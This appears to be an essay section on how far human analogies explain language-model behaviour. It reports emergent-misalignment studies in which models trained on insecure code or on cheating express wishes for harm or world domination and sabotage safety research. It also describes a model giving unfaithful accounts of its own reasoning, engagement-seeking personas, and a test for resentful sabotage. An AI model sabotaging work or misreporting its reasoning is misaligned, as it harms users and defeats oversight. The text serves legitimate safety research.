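The clearest experimental support comes from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Betley and others reported it in 2025, and Marks and colleagues describe the main result. Betley and others took a language model that already worked as an assistant and trained it further on simple programming requests, paired with answers that contained security flaws nobody had asked for. When asked about other subjects, the model sometimes expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world, although nothing in the extra training mentioned either.

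When researchers used the same flawed code but changed the requests so that users explicitly asked for insecure code, the model didn't become broadly misaligned. Since the answers were the same in both versions, learning to write bad code can't have been the whole cause. Changing the requests changed the sort of assistant that would give those answers.

Invented numbers show how this might work. Suppose the network starts out treating the Assistant as 95% likely to be honest and 5% likely to be malicious. An honest assistant slips a flaw into 1% of its answers by accident, and a malicious one puts a flaw into 50%. After one flawed answer,

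chance of malice = (0.05 × 0.50) ÷ (0.05 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 72%

If the user asked for the flaw, both sorts of assistant might supply it 90% of the time. The calculation becomes

(0.05 × 0.90) ÷ (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.90) = 5%

and the answer reveals nothing about the assistant's character. Marks and colleagues use this kind of updating as a guide, but they think the evidence doesn't support treating training as exactly equivalent to it.

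Anthropic's *The persona selection model* reports a similar result. Training Claude to cheat on programming tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. The problem went away when the training instructions explicitly asked it to cheat. Anthropic compares this to the difference between a child who learns to bully and one who learns to play a bully in a school play.

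Miles Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside versions of GPT-4o that had become misaligned in this way, and found a pattern of internal activity that they called a "toxic persona" feature. The model behaved worse when they strengthened the feature and better when they suppressed it. In ordinary pre-training text, the same feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. This is good evidence that the extra training drew on something the network had already learned from stories and speeches. It doesn't prove that this always happens, because, as Marks and colleagues admit, features from pre-training may be easier to interpret than those created by post-training.

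Researchers need to be careful with the human comparison even here. If a company ordered a programmer to write insecure code, the programmer might become careless or cynical but would be very unlikely to start planning world domination. The model behaved more like a novelist who learns that a character has planted a flaw in someone's software and makes him the villain. A researcher who reasoned only from how bad habits spread in people would have predicted a much milder result.

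### Thirty-six plus fifty-nine

A model can also sound human while working in quite a different way. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how researchers followed Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. They broke its internal activity into features, each of which responded to something recognisable, and traced how those features influenced the answer. They found two processes running at the same time:

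1. One estimated the size of the total. It treated the sum as roughly 36 plus 60 and arrived at a number near 92.
2. The other worked out only the last digit. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the correct answer. But when asked how it had found the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

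Researchers who studied other models also found methods that schools don't teach. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* reports a similar division of labour, in which some parts of a network mainly estimate the size of the answer and others work out properties such as whether it is odd or even. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a kind of spiral. They propose that the models add by rotating these points, much as someone can add hours by turning the hand of a clock.

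A dial with ten positions shows how this gives the last digit. Each step is 36°, so 6 is at 216° and 9 is at 324°. Together they make

216° + 324° = 540° = 360° + 180°

After one full turn the hand points to 180°, the position of 5.

People also give unreliable accounts of how their own minds work, as Goertzel and Yudkowsky found when they compared thoughts. Anthropic suggests a different reason for the model's mistake. The model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people had written, but it had to find its own way of doing arithmetic during training. It therefore explained its answer as a person would, which did not accurately describe what had happened inside the network.

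This is a serious problem for any safety test that relies on asking a model why it did something. However, human psychology can still suggest what to look for. In another example, the researchers gave the model a calculation involving the cosine of 23,423, which it couldn't do unaided, and told it the answer a user had reached. The model worked backwards from that answer to choose an intermediate step that would lead to it. Anyone who has watched a person defend a conclusion they had already reached might have suspected this, but the written steps looked like ordinary reasoning, so the researchers needed the tracing to confirm it.

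### Is there anything behind the character?

If the Assistant's character explained everything an AI system did, safety researchers could concentrate on making that character good. Marks and colleagues don't know whether the character explains everything, and they describe a range of possibilities. At one end, the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own. At the other, it is like an alien actor who plays the Assistant for reasons nobody understands and might one day stop.

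They also describe an intermediate possibility. Suppose a company trains a system to keep users talking. The network might learn to try a cheerful character, then a sympathetic one, and keep whichever holds the user's attention. None of these characters would want to prolong the conversation, but the system as a whole would act as though it did. A researcher who studied each character's personality would find nothing wrong.

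One experiment produced a result that the character alone doesn't easily explain. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message that offered two tasks and used a coin toss to choose between them. Heads meant a simple question about dice, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. The same tendency appeared across 50 versions of the test, whereas the network before post-training generally gave the two results about equal probability.

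The model was writing the user's words, so the Assistant's preferences should not have affected the result of a fair coin flip. Perhaps the network has preferences that aren't confined to the Assistant character. A more mundane explanation is that post-training made the model less likely to write anything that leads towards harmful content, whoever is speaking. Marks and colleagues don't think such observations settle the matter.

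There is better evidence that goal-directed behaviour doesn't have to come from human characters. In 2017 researchers at DeepMind trained networks to play chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level without showing them any human games. Those networks can't have borrowed their skill at winning from a human character, since their training included no text about one. Marks and colleagues expect language models to reuse the characters they already have, because adapting an existing mechanism is easier than learning a new one. But they also expect much longer post-training to create more opportunities for behaviour that no character explains. They hadn't noticed their account becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but it could still become so later.

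### Neither a person nor a lawnmower

In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, Yudkowsky and Soares warn against treating an AI as a human and against the opposite mistake of treating it as a "mere machine". They reject the claim that AIs will turn on humanity because people made them work without pay, since an AI need not have the machinery for resentment. They also reject the claim that an AI will blindly kill everyone, like a runaway lawnmower, because an AI that is good at predicting the world will know what its operators meant. They reject both arguments even though they think AI is likely to destroy humanity.

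Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the second mistake with Kasparov, who said in 1989 that no machine would ever beat him because a machine would lack intuition and imagination. In 1996 Deep Blue sacrificed a pawn in a way that he called "a wonderful and extremely human move". It had found the move by searching through possible continuations, without intuition or any love of chess. They see his prediction as anthropomorphism with an extra step. In their view, he assumed the human way of playing chess was the only good one, and concluded that a machine that couldn't play that way would play badly.

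Marks and colleagues take the unpaid AI more seriously. They think a network might portray an Assistant that believes people have mistreated it, and that such a character might take revenge on its developer. Partly for this reason, they recommend generally treating the Assistant as if it had moral status, whether or not it does. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Yudkowsky and Soares object to assuming human emotions "without further argument", and the network's training on human writing provides one. That argument supports a prediction about how the Assistant might act, but doesn't show that anything in the machine feels resentful. It doesn't support the same prediction about Deep Blue, or about a brain-like AGI whose only reward is a bank balance.

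Some critics would prefer safety researchers to give up most analogies, because they think people choose a comparison for the impression it makes and then treat it as an argument. Someone who wants AI to seem dangerous compares it to a chimpanzee raised in a human home, which may attack its owners when it grows up. But a golden retriever also grows up in a human home, and the comparison doesn't show that AI is more like the chimpanzee. This objection doesn't apply to Byrnes's wolves and chimpanzees as long as he uses them only to show that a loving home isn't always enough. They would be poor evidence of how often an AI will turn on people.

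The same critics recommend arguing from the details of real systems instead, which is good advice when those details are available. For future systems they often aren't, and a critic who extrapolates from today's chatbots is also assuming that one kind of machine will resemble another. Drexler complains that safety researchers picture every capable system as an animal. They can still make that comparison if they can identify the shared feature that makes it relevant.

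### How to test a comparison

Suppose a company's language model writes software for many customers, and somebody worries that it will sabotage its work for those who insult it, as a resentful employee might. Five questions would help the company decide how seriously to take this worry.

1. **How could the machine have acquired the trait?** Engineers might have copied it from a brain, or the machine might have learned it from human writing or from rewards that favoured it. Human writing contains many people who take revenge for insults, so this model could have learned to do the same. If nobody can suggest a route, the comparison is only a guess.
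2. **Does that route cover the situation?** Stories about insulted employees are common. Stories about one employee working as 50 simultaneous copies, none of which remembers yesterday, are not, so the comparison is weaker if the model works in that way.
3. **Would another human comparison predict the opposite?** Nurses and waiters often stay polite to people who insult them, and they appear in the training data too. Post-training probably favours their example, so the company can't settle the question by thinking about employees.
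4. **Is there evidence besides what the machine says?** A resentful character might deny being resentful, and so would a model that had merely learned to give polite answers. Its denial therefore does little to distinguish them. Nor would it help much to find that the model's internal activity resembles a brain's, since the two can match without working alike.
5. **What would happen if the comparison were wrong?** Insults might make the model's work worse simply by distracting it. The company could give it equal amounts of work for a rude customer and a polite one in the same session, and see where the flaws appear.

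The last question allows the company to measure the strength of its evidence. Suppose a resentful model would put 90% of its flaws in the rude customer's files, while a distracted one would put only half of them there. Each flaw in the rude customer's files is then 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8 times as likely if the model is resentful. If the first five flaws all turn up there, and each is independent of the others, the combined ratio is

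1.8⁵ ≈ 19

The company would then have good evidence that this model acts like a resentful employee in this kind of work. It would need to repeat the test after retraining the model, because new training can change the character.
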